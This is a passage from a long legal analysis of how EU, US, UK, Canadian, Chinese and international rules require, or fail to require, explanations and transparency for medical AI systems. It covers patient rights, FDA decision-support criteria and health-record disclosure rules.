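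Companies also cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. Giorgetti and colleagues, whose article appeared the day after the judgment, wrote that it was unclear what information about the logic involved the GDPR requires, but the judgment has made this much clearer, at least for decisions under Article 22.

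Patients whose doctor made the decision still have the right of access to their personal data under Article 15. The CJEU treated a credit profile as data the person could obtain under this right, so a medical score probably qualifies too. The sepsis patient could obtain the lactate reading the system used and the 60% score it produced, and could have a mistaken reading corrected. They couldn't use the right of access to find out why the system gave lactate so much weight.

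The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025. The AI Act amendments have since passed, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, so it still applies if a doctor or nurse makes the final decision.

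But the right extends only to decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Most medical AI is high-risk by the other route, through Annex I. Annex III does include some uses in or around healthcare:

- software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare
- software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance
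- software that classifies emergency calls or dispatches emergency services
- software that triages patients in emergency care

A patient could therefore ask for an explanation if software put them at the back of an emergency department queue, but not if a scan-reading program missed their tumour. The list is unlikely to grow soon. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes.

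Even patients who have the right may learn little about the model. Giorgetti and colleagues read Article 86 as covering only the AI's role, not how it works or what it produced. This reading seems slightly too narrow, because Article 86 also mentions the main elements of the decision, but those could be the human's reasons. A triage nurse might explain that the software gave the patient low priority and that she agreed because his pulse and breathing were normal. That explanation would arguably satisfy Article 86 even if nobody knew why the software ranked him low.

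Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but patients almost certainly can't use it before December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the provision on start dates, postpones only parts of Chapter III, which contains the high-risk rules, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. However, the exemption for older systems, as reworded in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), seems to cover Article 86 too, because it isn't limited to the high-risk rules. The cut-off for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, so every triage program now in use is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date.

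The first patients able to use the right will probably be those assessed by a new or substantially redesigned system after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned, which might extend the right to patients assessed by older software at some public hospitals.

The pending revision of the device rules could narrow the right to an explanation before anyone uses it. If legislators move the MDR to Section B of Annex I, only a few provisions of the AI Act will apply to high-risk medical devices under Article 2(2), and Article 86 isn't one of them. Triage software can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. On a literal reading, patients would lose the right for such software too, although a court might decide that the software's listing in Annex III preserves the right.

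### Being told that AI was used

Some laws require telling patients about AI but not explaining its output. Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, as Stanciu (2025) describes it, deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them. This duty is one of the postponed high-risk rules and also starts in December 2027.

Italy already has a broader duty of this kind. Article 7 of its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients the right to know that AI is being used in their care. The government's original bill also included a right to information about the logic behind the decision, but the final law omits it. The same article reserves every medical decision to doctors. This protects patients from fully automated care, but it also means that the stronger right to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR should rarely apply to treatment in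 Italy.

In the United States, several states have passed laws on AI in patient care and in insurers' decisions about which treatments to cover. Most of these laws require notice or human review:

| State | In patient care | In insurers' coverage decisions |
|---|---|---|
| California | AB 3030, since January 2025: clinical messages written by generative AI must carry a disclaimer and tell patients how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message | SB 1120, since January 2025: only a licensed clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary |
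| Texas | SB 1188, since September 2025: practitioners must tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis. HB 149, since January 2026: providers must disclose AI used in care, normally by the date of the first treatment | SB 815, since September 2025: an automated system may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Colorado | SB 24-205, as passed in 2024: notice before an important decision involving AI, and the main reasons if it goes against the patient | Mostly left to separate insurance rules |

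A notice at least lets a patient ask questions or seek a second opinion. But a Texas doctor can comply by telling patients that the clinic uses AI to help read scans, which doesn't explain why the software classified a particular patient's scan as normal.

Colorado's law came closest to the European idea of an explanation, because the reasons had to include how much the AI contributed and in what way. But it exempted some AI recommendations that a healthcare provider must act on, so a doctor's involvement could again remove the right to an explanation. Legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and the state kept revising it, so anyone relying on it needs to check which version applies.

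For insurance, the more useful rights are older than the AI laws. California and Texas both require insurers to give their reasons, including the clinical grounds, when they refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary, whether or not software was involved. A patient whose insurer won't pay for a scan can find out which criteria she failed to meet, but the refusal letter might not mention that software had picked out her request for review.

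### What informed consent adds

In most countries, doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks and the alternatives before the patient agrees to it. This duty applies when a doctor makes the decision, a situation the GDPR right usually does not cover. In Britain, the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* judgment of 2015 requires doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant.

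Patients might care a great deal that the software misses more tumours in women with dense breasts, or that the doctor is recommending surgery mainly because of an output that nobody has been able to check. Consent law could plausibly require a doctor to mention either. Few patients would care much about how a neural network weighs the pixels of a scan. Informed consent therefore mostly gives patients transparency about the system and how far the doctor relies on it, rather than explainability. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and patients can validly consent to them on evidence about benefits and risks.

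Giorgetti and colleagues think that explanations matter more than this suggests. Doctors who don't understand an output will struggle to tell patients what it means and to take their values into account, and they may be liable if the patient's choice wasn't properly informed. Giorgetti and colleagues also consider letting patients choose between a very accurate system that nobody can explain and a less accurate one they can understand, but doubt that this would be enough for an informed choice until the scientific community has validated such systems.

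In practice, patients may also have no obvious occasion to ask about the software. Doctors seek consent for treatments and invasive tests, but software may read a routine scan without any such conversation. If it misses an abnormality, the doctor might propose no treatment, so there would be no later consent discussion either.

### After a patient is harmed

An injured patient in the EU may be able to get more information by suing than they could have demanded beforehand. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A patient need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

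A patient could find it almost impossible to prove that a neural network is defective, so the directive makes this easier. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which is close to ordering an explanation. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

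Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the patient shows that what they allege is likely. The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, which should be easier if it can show why its model gave the disputed result. Unexplainable models are therefore riskier to sell, although the directive doesn't require anyone to explain them.

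A wrong result alone won't usually show that a defect is likely. A program that detects 90% of sepsis cases misses one in ten even when it works as designed. The patient would need more evidence, such as records showing that the program missed far more cases than the manufacturer had stated, or that it ignored an abnormal lactate reading.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act give patients no rights of their own, but a breach could help a patient win compensation. Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 13 applies to devices, a patient could argue that the instructions left out what the doctor needed to interpret the score.

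These presumptions apply only to claims against manufacturers and others liable for the product. A patient who sues a doctor for trusting a bad score, or a hospital for buying the software, has to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

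## What does US law require of clinical software?

US federal law doesn't generally require medical AI to explain its outputs. But companies can keep some software outside medical device regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations, so companies have a strong commercial reason to explain that basis. For software it does regulate, the FDA mainly wants evidence that the product is safe and works. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required suppliers of electronic health records to disclose facts about their predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

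### The four criteria for an exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which narrowed the legal definition of a medical device, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The definition no longer covers clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, if the software meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

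1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
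4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes a large share of medical AI from the exemption. Software that analyzes scans is always a device, so explaining its results with a heat map doesn't exempt it. FDA's guidance on the four criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), also treats a series of closely spaced measurements as a pattern. One blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a sensor under the skin doesn't. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers instead of professionals.

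The fourth criterion is the closest that federal law comes to a general explainability requirement, but it works differently from Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. A US company that can't explain its software hasn't broken any law, but its software is regulated as a device. Companies decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, and FDA may object later. The fourth criterion concerns what a company intends its software to enable, so the software doesn't become a device just because a doctor never looks at the basis for a recommendation.

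### What clinicians must be able to review

FDA reissued its guidance on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, so a company may satisfy the fourth criterion in another way. FDA recommends giving clinicians four kinds of information, starting with what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The company should also identify the software's medical inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data need to be.

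The third kind of information is a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm. It should cover the general approach (such as a panel of experts or machine learning), the data used, and the results of clinical studies. A doctor can then judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own and where the software might perform poorly. Finally, the output should highlight relevant facts about the individual patient, including any unknowns, such as a missing or unexpected test result.

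FDA applies these recommendations to a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys have almost stopped working. The tool matches the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details from the medical record to clinical guidelines, and it meets the fourth criterion. A second tool, which suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails that criterion even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites.

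| Information | Kidney-disease tool (meets the criterion) | Mammogram tool (fails the criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly identified; use is not urgent | Clearly identified; use is not urgent |
| Inputs | Identified, with requirements for data quality | Doctor can't tell which information the tool considers |
| Development and validation | Plain-language description; names the guidelines, which set out the studies behind them | No details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on factors such as breast density |
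| The individual patient | Shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and flags missing inputs | Doctor can't tell which key variables influenced the recommendation |

A kidney specialist can fully review the first tool's basis without seeing its code. They can read the guideline, compare it with the patient's results and reach a conclusion independently of the software. FDA expects companies to supply adequate background information even if their software is complex or proprietary, but sources, data and a general account of the logic can be enough. A company can therefore meet the criterion while keeping the model's internals secret.

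Sometimes the basis for a recommendation is mostly published research. Two of FDA's examples are programs that rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program meets the criterion because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, and FDA treats it as a device even though it tells doctors exactly which patient information it uses.

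The "basis" is less clear for a neural network, which follows no guideline. FDA mentions AI techniques as one approach a company might describe, so it doesn't rule them out. Suppose a company reports that it trained a network on 80,000 hospital stays, describes the patients, gives the error rates and flags missing inputs. A doctor could judge whether the network is usually right about similar patients, but couldn't work through its reasons for advising surgery for a particular patient.

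FDA's objections to the mammogram tool suggest that this wouldn't be enough, because the doctor also needs to know which key variables influenced the recommendation. That looks like a request for a local explanation, and feature attribution would be an obvious way to provide it. However, FDA doesn't recommend any test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. It suggests some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but clinicians could find an explanation usable even if it misdescribed the model.

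### Why urgent uses fail

In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA argues that urgency also makes errors from automation bias more likely, because doctors have less time to consider other information. They may follow bad advice, or do nothing because the software raised no alert.

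Whether FDA oversees clinical software can depend more on how soon the predicted event could happen than on how the software works. In one of FDA's examples, software estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. FDA doesn't intend to apply the device rules to it. FDA does intend to oversee the same software when it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, even if the inputs and explanation are identical.

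FDA doesn't set a cutoff in hours for when a decision counts as urgent. It is willing to leave unregulated a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during a hospital stay. It also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, even though a doctor might have days to respond. Companies whose software predicts events between one day and 90 days ahead will have to judge for themselves or ask FDA.

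Sepsis alarms are clearly regulated. FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and alerts a professional. Adding a SHAP chart or switching to an interpretable model wouldn't change this, even if the new model were a scoring rule short enough for a nurse to add up by hand.

This seems too strict if the purpose is only to give clinicians enough time to understand the reasons. It makes more sense if FDA doubts that clinicians will stop to question an alarm. A simple score can also be badly wrong, for instance if its designers chose the wrong threshold, and a nurse won't discover that by checking the arithmetic.

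### How the guidance changed from 2022

FDA's previous final guidance, from September 2022, drew criticism, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. The biggest change in the new version affects the third criterion. In 2022, FDA considered software a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2026 version more explicitly allows single recommendations, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

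Under the change, software that offers a single recommendation is still legally a device, but FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA calls this "enforcement discretion" and could reverse the policy without any new law. The fourth criterion still applies, so the software must let doctors review the basis for its recommendation.

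FDA also moved most of its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The National Law Review found that at least one passage still applied urgency to the third criterion, possibly through an oversight. When FDA reissued the guidance three weeks later, it deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions but kept several examples in which urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4". The move makes little practical difference to companies because software must meet both criteria. But it ties the treatment of urgent software more closely to explanation, since FDA's stated concern is now that clinicians won't have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

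A smaller change in wording may matter more for explainability. The 2022 version recommended a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. The 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", with a level of detail that suits the user, and says only that the summary "could include" logic and methods. It also advises companies to avoid information overload by putting the most useful information first. A company with a complex model could reasonably read this as permission to say less about how the model works. The mammogram example suggests otherwise, and FDA would probably have to decide case by case.

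Overall, the 2026 guidance lets more software avoid FDA review. The fourth criterion therefore matters more, because for much of this software a clinician's own review replaces FDA's.

### What FDA requires of the software it reviews

FDA limits the guidance to the exemption, so companies whose software is a device can't treat the four kinds of information as a list of requirements. The standard for devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is reasonable assurance that the product is safe and effective for its intended use. Neither the Act nor FDA's general device regulations require a device to give reasons for its outputs.

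The usual route to market, showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device, may discourage companies from adding explanations. If an earlier program marks suspected lung nodules without an explanation, a new program that marks them equally well doesn't need to include one. If the company adds a heat map, FDA may also question whether radiologists might misread it.

The general rules on labelling, which includes instructions for use, require transparency rather than explainability. For prescription devices, which include most software for clinicians, companies must provide the information that practitioners need to use the device safely, such as its purposes, hazards and precautions, and the labelling must not be false or misleading. A doctor should therefore learn from the labelling when to use a sepsis score and what precautions to take, but may not learn why a patient scored 60%.

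So doctors should be able to see the basis for a recommendation if FDA never reviewed the software, but not necessarily if it did. This is reasonable if explanation substitutes for review, with either a doctor checking each recommendation or FDA checking the product. It is less reasonable if doctors need explanations to catch the errors that reviewed products still make.

FDA has used non-binding documents to encourage companies to go further. The transparency principles it issued with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 cover who needs information about a machine-learning device, what they need and why, and where, when and how to provide it. The audience includes clinicians, patients and the people who buy devices for hospitals. The principles list the model's logic as one of many things that may be worth sharing, alongside its purpose, performance, known biases and gaps in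 the training data. They also suggest giving people information when they need it, for example through an on-screen warning before a risky step.

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on what companies should include in their applications for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that the labelling state that the device uses AI, describe the model's inputs and outputs, and explain how the AI helps the device do its job. It also recommends including the development data, test results for different patient groups, and known limitations. The draft includes an example model card, which is a short standard summary of these facts. Nearly all of this is transparency, since a company could complete the card without explaining any single output.

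The draft has less force than the guidance on decision support because FDA issued it for comment rather than as final recommendations. FDA had planned to finalise it in the fiscal year that ended September 2026, so companies preparing an application should check for a final version before relying on the draft.

### Rules for particular types of device

More specific requirements can come from "special controls", which are binding rules for one type of device. FDA often writes them when it authorises the first device of a new type through its De Novo pathway, which is for products of low to moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market. Later devices of that type must meet the same controls.

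In 2018, FDA authorised software that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. The special controls for this type of software, in section 870.2210 of FDA's regulations, require the company to give FDA a full technical description, including any proprietary algorithms, and a scientific justification for the prediction. The company must also show that it has dealt with the risk that users will misinterpret the output. The labelling must state the main assumptions behind the calculation and explain how to interpret the results. These requirements come fairly close to requiring an explanation for clinicians, but they concern the method in general and give an anaesthetist no right to know why the software raised an alert for a particular patient.

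In April 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from up to 22 measurements. Its classification, in section 880.6316, describes such software as an aid that clinicians shouldn't use as the sole basis for assessing whether a patient has sepsis. The fourth criterion similarly says that clinicians shouldn't rely primarily on the software. But the classification doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method of explaining a score. A doctor can avoid relying on the score alone by examining the patient and ordering more tests, without knowing what produced the score.

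FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR in April 2018 is the clearest example of a medical AI system reaching the US market on performance alone. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. It was the first AI device FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that they don't and should return in 12 months. It doesn't have to show which parts of the photograph led to the result.

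FDA relied on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those who did not. The special controls for this type of software, in section 886.1100, also require companies to test how accurate the software is under realistic conditions, how results vary between users and cameras, and whether their training teaches staff to take good photographs. The labelling must summarise the clinical results, describe the patients in the study and warn users about the software's limits.

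The same controls require full documentation of the software's technical parameters, including its algorithms, so FDA receives an account of the model, while the person who operates the camera gets only the result. This documentation resembles the technical file that the EU's AI Act requires for notified bodies. IDx-DR combines the outputs of separate detectors for visible signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, which makes its general logic easier for an assessor to follow than that of a network that maps a whole photograph straight to a diagnosis.

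The lack of an explanation may not matter much to the immediate user here, because someone without training in eye disease would struggle to tell whether the software had mistaken a speck of dust for a haemorrhage. If IDx-DR wrongly reports disease, the eye specialist can find the mistake by examining the patient. Missed cases are more worrying, because a patient with a negative result may see no specialist for another year. In the study, the software missed about one in eight patients with the disease. A specialist could catch some of these errors by reviewing the photographs, with or without an explanation, but that would remove the main benefit of an autonomous system.

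### Disclosure rules for health records

Hospitals also get predictive tools in their electronic health record systems, and many of these tools never go through FDA review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so ONC's conditions apply widely.

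In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which used this programme to make AI more transparent. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them, these included:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
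- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the requirements applied to any tool a developer supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it. They applied whether or not the tool was a medical device. For example, they covered a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, even if FDA didn't regulate it.

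None of the 31 attributes explained an individual output. A hospital might learn that the developer had trained its readmission score mostly on older patients in large cities, and decide not to use it in a rural children's clinic, but a doctor could not learn from the attributes why one patient scored 40%. HTI-1 was therefore a transparency rule, mostly useful to the people who choose and monitor software.

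In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, to remove the AI requirements. The rule would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC argued the disclosures had not been shown to be clinically useful, and also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

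The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, is much milder overall, eliminating only 14 criteria and leaving 39 untouched. But it still removes in full both the source attributes for predictive tools and the risk-management requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026 (*Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO), when the requirements will have lasted just under two years.

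According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three main reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of health record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes to certification, but its statement didn't mention the AI disclosures. A large majority of commenters on the removal opposed it.

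The point about clinicians is plausible but not decisive. As some commenters argued, the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who would consult the disclosures before switching a tool on and again if it performed badly. Few doctors read a drug's evidence file before prescribing it, but somebody at the hospital or the regulator should. Two years is also a short time to demonstrate a clinical benefit, especially for a rule that might lead a hospital to quietly decide against buying a poor product.

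The cost argument is hard to assess from the published total. The Department of Health and Human Services estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely. The estimate covers the entire rule, including many changes unrelated to AI. It also counts savings for developers, but hospitals that still want the information may have to spend time and money getting it themselves.

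Leaving safety to FDA is the weakest of the three reasons, because many of these tools are outside FDA's review. Some qualify for the decision support exemption, and others, such as software that predicts missed appointments, may fall under a separate exemption for administrative support. Companies that rely on the decision support exemption still have to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. This requirement partly overlaps with the source attributes, but companies judge for themselves whether they meet it. Under HTI-1, by contrast, developers needed certification and could lose it if they didn't comply.

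The anti-discrimination rule doesn't fill the gap either, since it places a duty on hospitals rather than developers. Providers that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and try to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals could use the source attributes to check whether a predictive tool used such characteristics. From 28 December, they will no longer have a guaranteed source of the information they need to meet this duty. State laws on AI in healthcare offer little help with this.

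Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that gets its predictive tools bundled with its record system will find it much harder.

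## What do other countries require of medical AI?

South Korea requires companies to explain the results of "high-impact" AI, a category that can include medical devices, as far as this is technically feasible. Britain, Canada, China, Japan, Australia, Singapore and India have no equivalent AI statute for medicine, and their device regulators ask for explanations in non-binding guidance, if at all. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill with a right to an explanation, but at the start of 2026 it still needed the lower house's approval. Several of these countries also give patients such a right through data protection law, usually only when no human made the decision.

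### The shared principles

Much of the wording on explanation comes from two international bodies that have no power to make binding rules. One is the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which device regulators agree on common approaches. All the countries in this section are members except India, which is an affiliate. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes them as practically identical to those the British, US and Canadian regulators published in 2021.

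Principle 9 lists what users should receive, including the device's purpose, its performance in relevant patient groups, the data behind it, its known limits and, "to the extent possible", the basis for the model's output. No other item has that qualification, so the regulators evidently expected that some companies couldn't supply the basis.

Principle 7 could matter more in practice. It calls for testing the clinician and the software together to see whether users understand the outputs and whether they might rely on them too much. A sepsis program with a misleading SHAP chart might do badly in these tests, even if nobody had compared the chart with the model.

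IMDRF describes the principles as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators, not as rules for companies. Members decide whether to adopt IMDRF documents and self-report their adoption, according to IMDRF's survey of member countries (IMDRF, 2025).

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) addresses explanation in more detail. It encourages manufacturers to weigh the risks and benefits of an unexplainable model for its particular users and setting while they are still choosing the model, because the underlying structure is hard to change later. Less explainable models may also need more clinical evaluation because, according to IMDRF, clinicians have to trust a product before they will adopt it. This reason is somewhat different from needing to make up for a loss of safety.

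The draft's definitions are a bit muddled. IMDRF follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in saying that explainability concerns a system's mechanisms, while interpretability concerns what its output means. But it then restates interpretability as users' ability to understand how the device arrives at its output, which is close to its definition of explainability. Like Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, the draft therefore leaves open whether error rates are enough or users need reasons. IMDRF calls the draft neither regulation nor guidance, so it will be up to each country to decide.

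The other body, the World Health Organization (WHO), treats explanation as an ethical principle. Its 2021 guidance, reissued by the UN's telecommunications agency as ITU (2022), calls for AI to be explainable "to the extent possible" and in a way suited to the recipient's capacity to understand. WHO accepts that full explainability may reduce accuracy. It wants every algorithm rigorously tested in the settings where people will use it, and it holds hospitals responsible for decisions made by their algorithms even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

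A WHO and ITU working group that included several regulators was more specific about when to accept a black box. According to ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), simple models such as decision trees often do as well as or better than complex ones when training data are limited, while deep learning may be more accurate with large and complex datasets. If the risk of harm is high, the group suggests discussing whether additional validation could make up for a model that people can't interpret. It also raises the possibility of first authorising some systems only for "AI-ready" hospitals, which would have strict surveillance and a backup in case the algorithm fails. The working group, too, says its document is not guidance or policy.

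Extra validation seems a sensible fallback, but it doesn't fully replace an explanation. Knowing from validation that a program misses one tumour in ten doesn't help a radiologist notice when the scan on the screen is one of the misses.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are binding and largely carry over the EU rules that preceded the MDR. Northern Ireland follows the MDR itself. The 2002 regulations don't mention explainability. As under the MDR, manufacturers must reduce use errors and supply instructions and warnings, but they don't necessarily have to give reasons for the AI's outputs.

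A company may sell a model whose outputs it can't explain if the evidence on safety and performance is good enough. For some software, nobody outside the company checks that evidence before sale, because the 2002 rules put many programs in the lowest risk class, while the EU's newer Rule 11 would put them in a higher one.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has acknowledged that its rules barely cover explainability. Its 2022 plan for reforming software regulation included a project called Glass Box, on how well people can interpret AI devices and how interpretability affects safety. In 2024 the MHRA issued the transparency principles jointly with the FDA and the Canadian regulator. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work through regulatory problems using real products. Explainability was one of the problems in the pilot.

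The UK is also reforming its medical device rules more widely. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and the government plans to replace the pre-market rules and move more software into higher risk classes. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was due to recommend a new framework in 2026.

With higher risk classes, an outside assessor would review more companies' evidence and could ask how a model works, but there would still be no new duty to explain anything to doctors. Great Britain still accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so a British explainability rule would miss many products unless ministers applied it to CE-marked devices too.

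### Canada

Canadian companies need a licence to sell any medical device above the lowest of four risk classes. The binding Medical Devices Regulations require devices to be safe and effective but contain no general duty to explain an output. Health Canada addresses explanation in its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), which describes what to include in a licence application. Health Canada presents these items as information to consider, and the evidence it expects depends on the device's risk.

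In its guidance, Health Canada suggests giving its reviewers, "if available", an explanation of how the system works, which known factors influence the output and how to interpret the system's behaviour. Its examples are feature attributions, heat maps and a description of how the output changes when the inputs change, which is close to a counterfactual. It also suggests that the labelling explain to users how the system works, including feature attributions or influential factors, again if available. If the software displays heat maps or confidence scores, the instructions should explain how to read them.

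The phrase "if available" gives companies a good deal of freedom, because Health Canada doesn't ask them to build an explanation feature. It may even slightly favour companies without one, since a competitor that built a heat map has to submit a description of it for review.

Under Health Canada's guidance, a company that lacks any of the listed items should justify the gap or provide something else. The maker of a neural network might argue that no reliable explanation method exists for its model and instead offer detailed results for different groups of patients, along with an estimate of the uncertainty in each output. Health Canada doesn't set out what makes a justification acceptable, so the reviewer decides.

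Health Canada can also attach binding conditions to a licence, such as further tests after approval. In principle, it could approve an unexplainable sepsis program on condition that the company keeps checking its accuracy. That would address the risk that the program gets worse over time, but it wouldn't help a doctor judge an individual score.

Two other parts of the guidance are relevant to explanations that a company does provide. Health Canada wants the risk analysis to consider automation bias, including cases where users ignore data that contradict the software. It also treats websites, brochures and other marketing material as labelling if they make claims about the machine learning, and Canadian law prohibits false or misleading labelling. A company that advertised its program as "explainable" might therefore have to justify that claim. However, the guidance doesn't suggest any test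 of whether a heat map or feature attribution is faithful to the model.

Canada generally lacks binding rules on AI explanation, and the main exception is Quebec's privacy law. A federal bill that would have created general duties for high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

### China

In China, the National Medical Products Administration regulates medical devices under binding regulations from the State Council, the country's cabinet. The administration's review centre published a guideline on AI devices in March 2022. Like the centre's other guidelines, it is not legally enforceable, and applicants may use another approach if they support it with detailed research and validation. But the reviewers who assess applications also use the guideline, so companies have good reason to follow it.

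The guideline distinguishes "white-box" from "black-box" algorithms (all terms here are translated from the Chinese), largely by whether people can relate the features the algorithm uses to existing medical knowledge. For a black-box algorithm, the company should analyse which factors affect its performance. The guideline also recommends connecting the algorithm to medical knowledge to make it more explainable.

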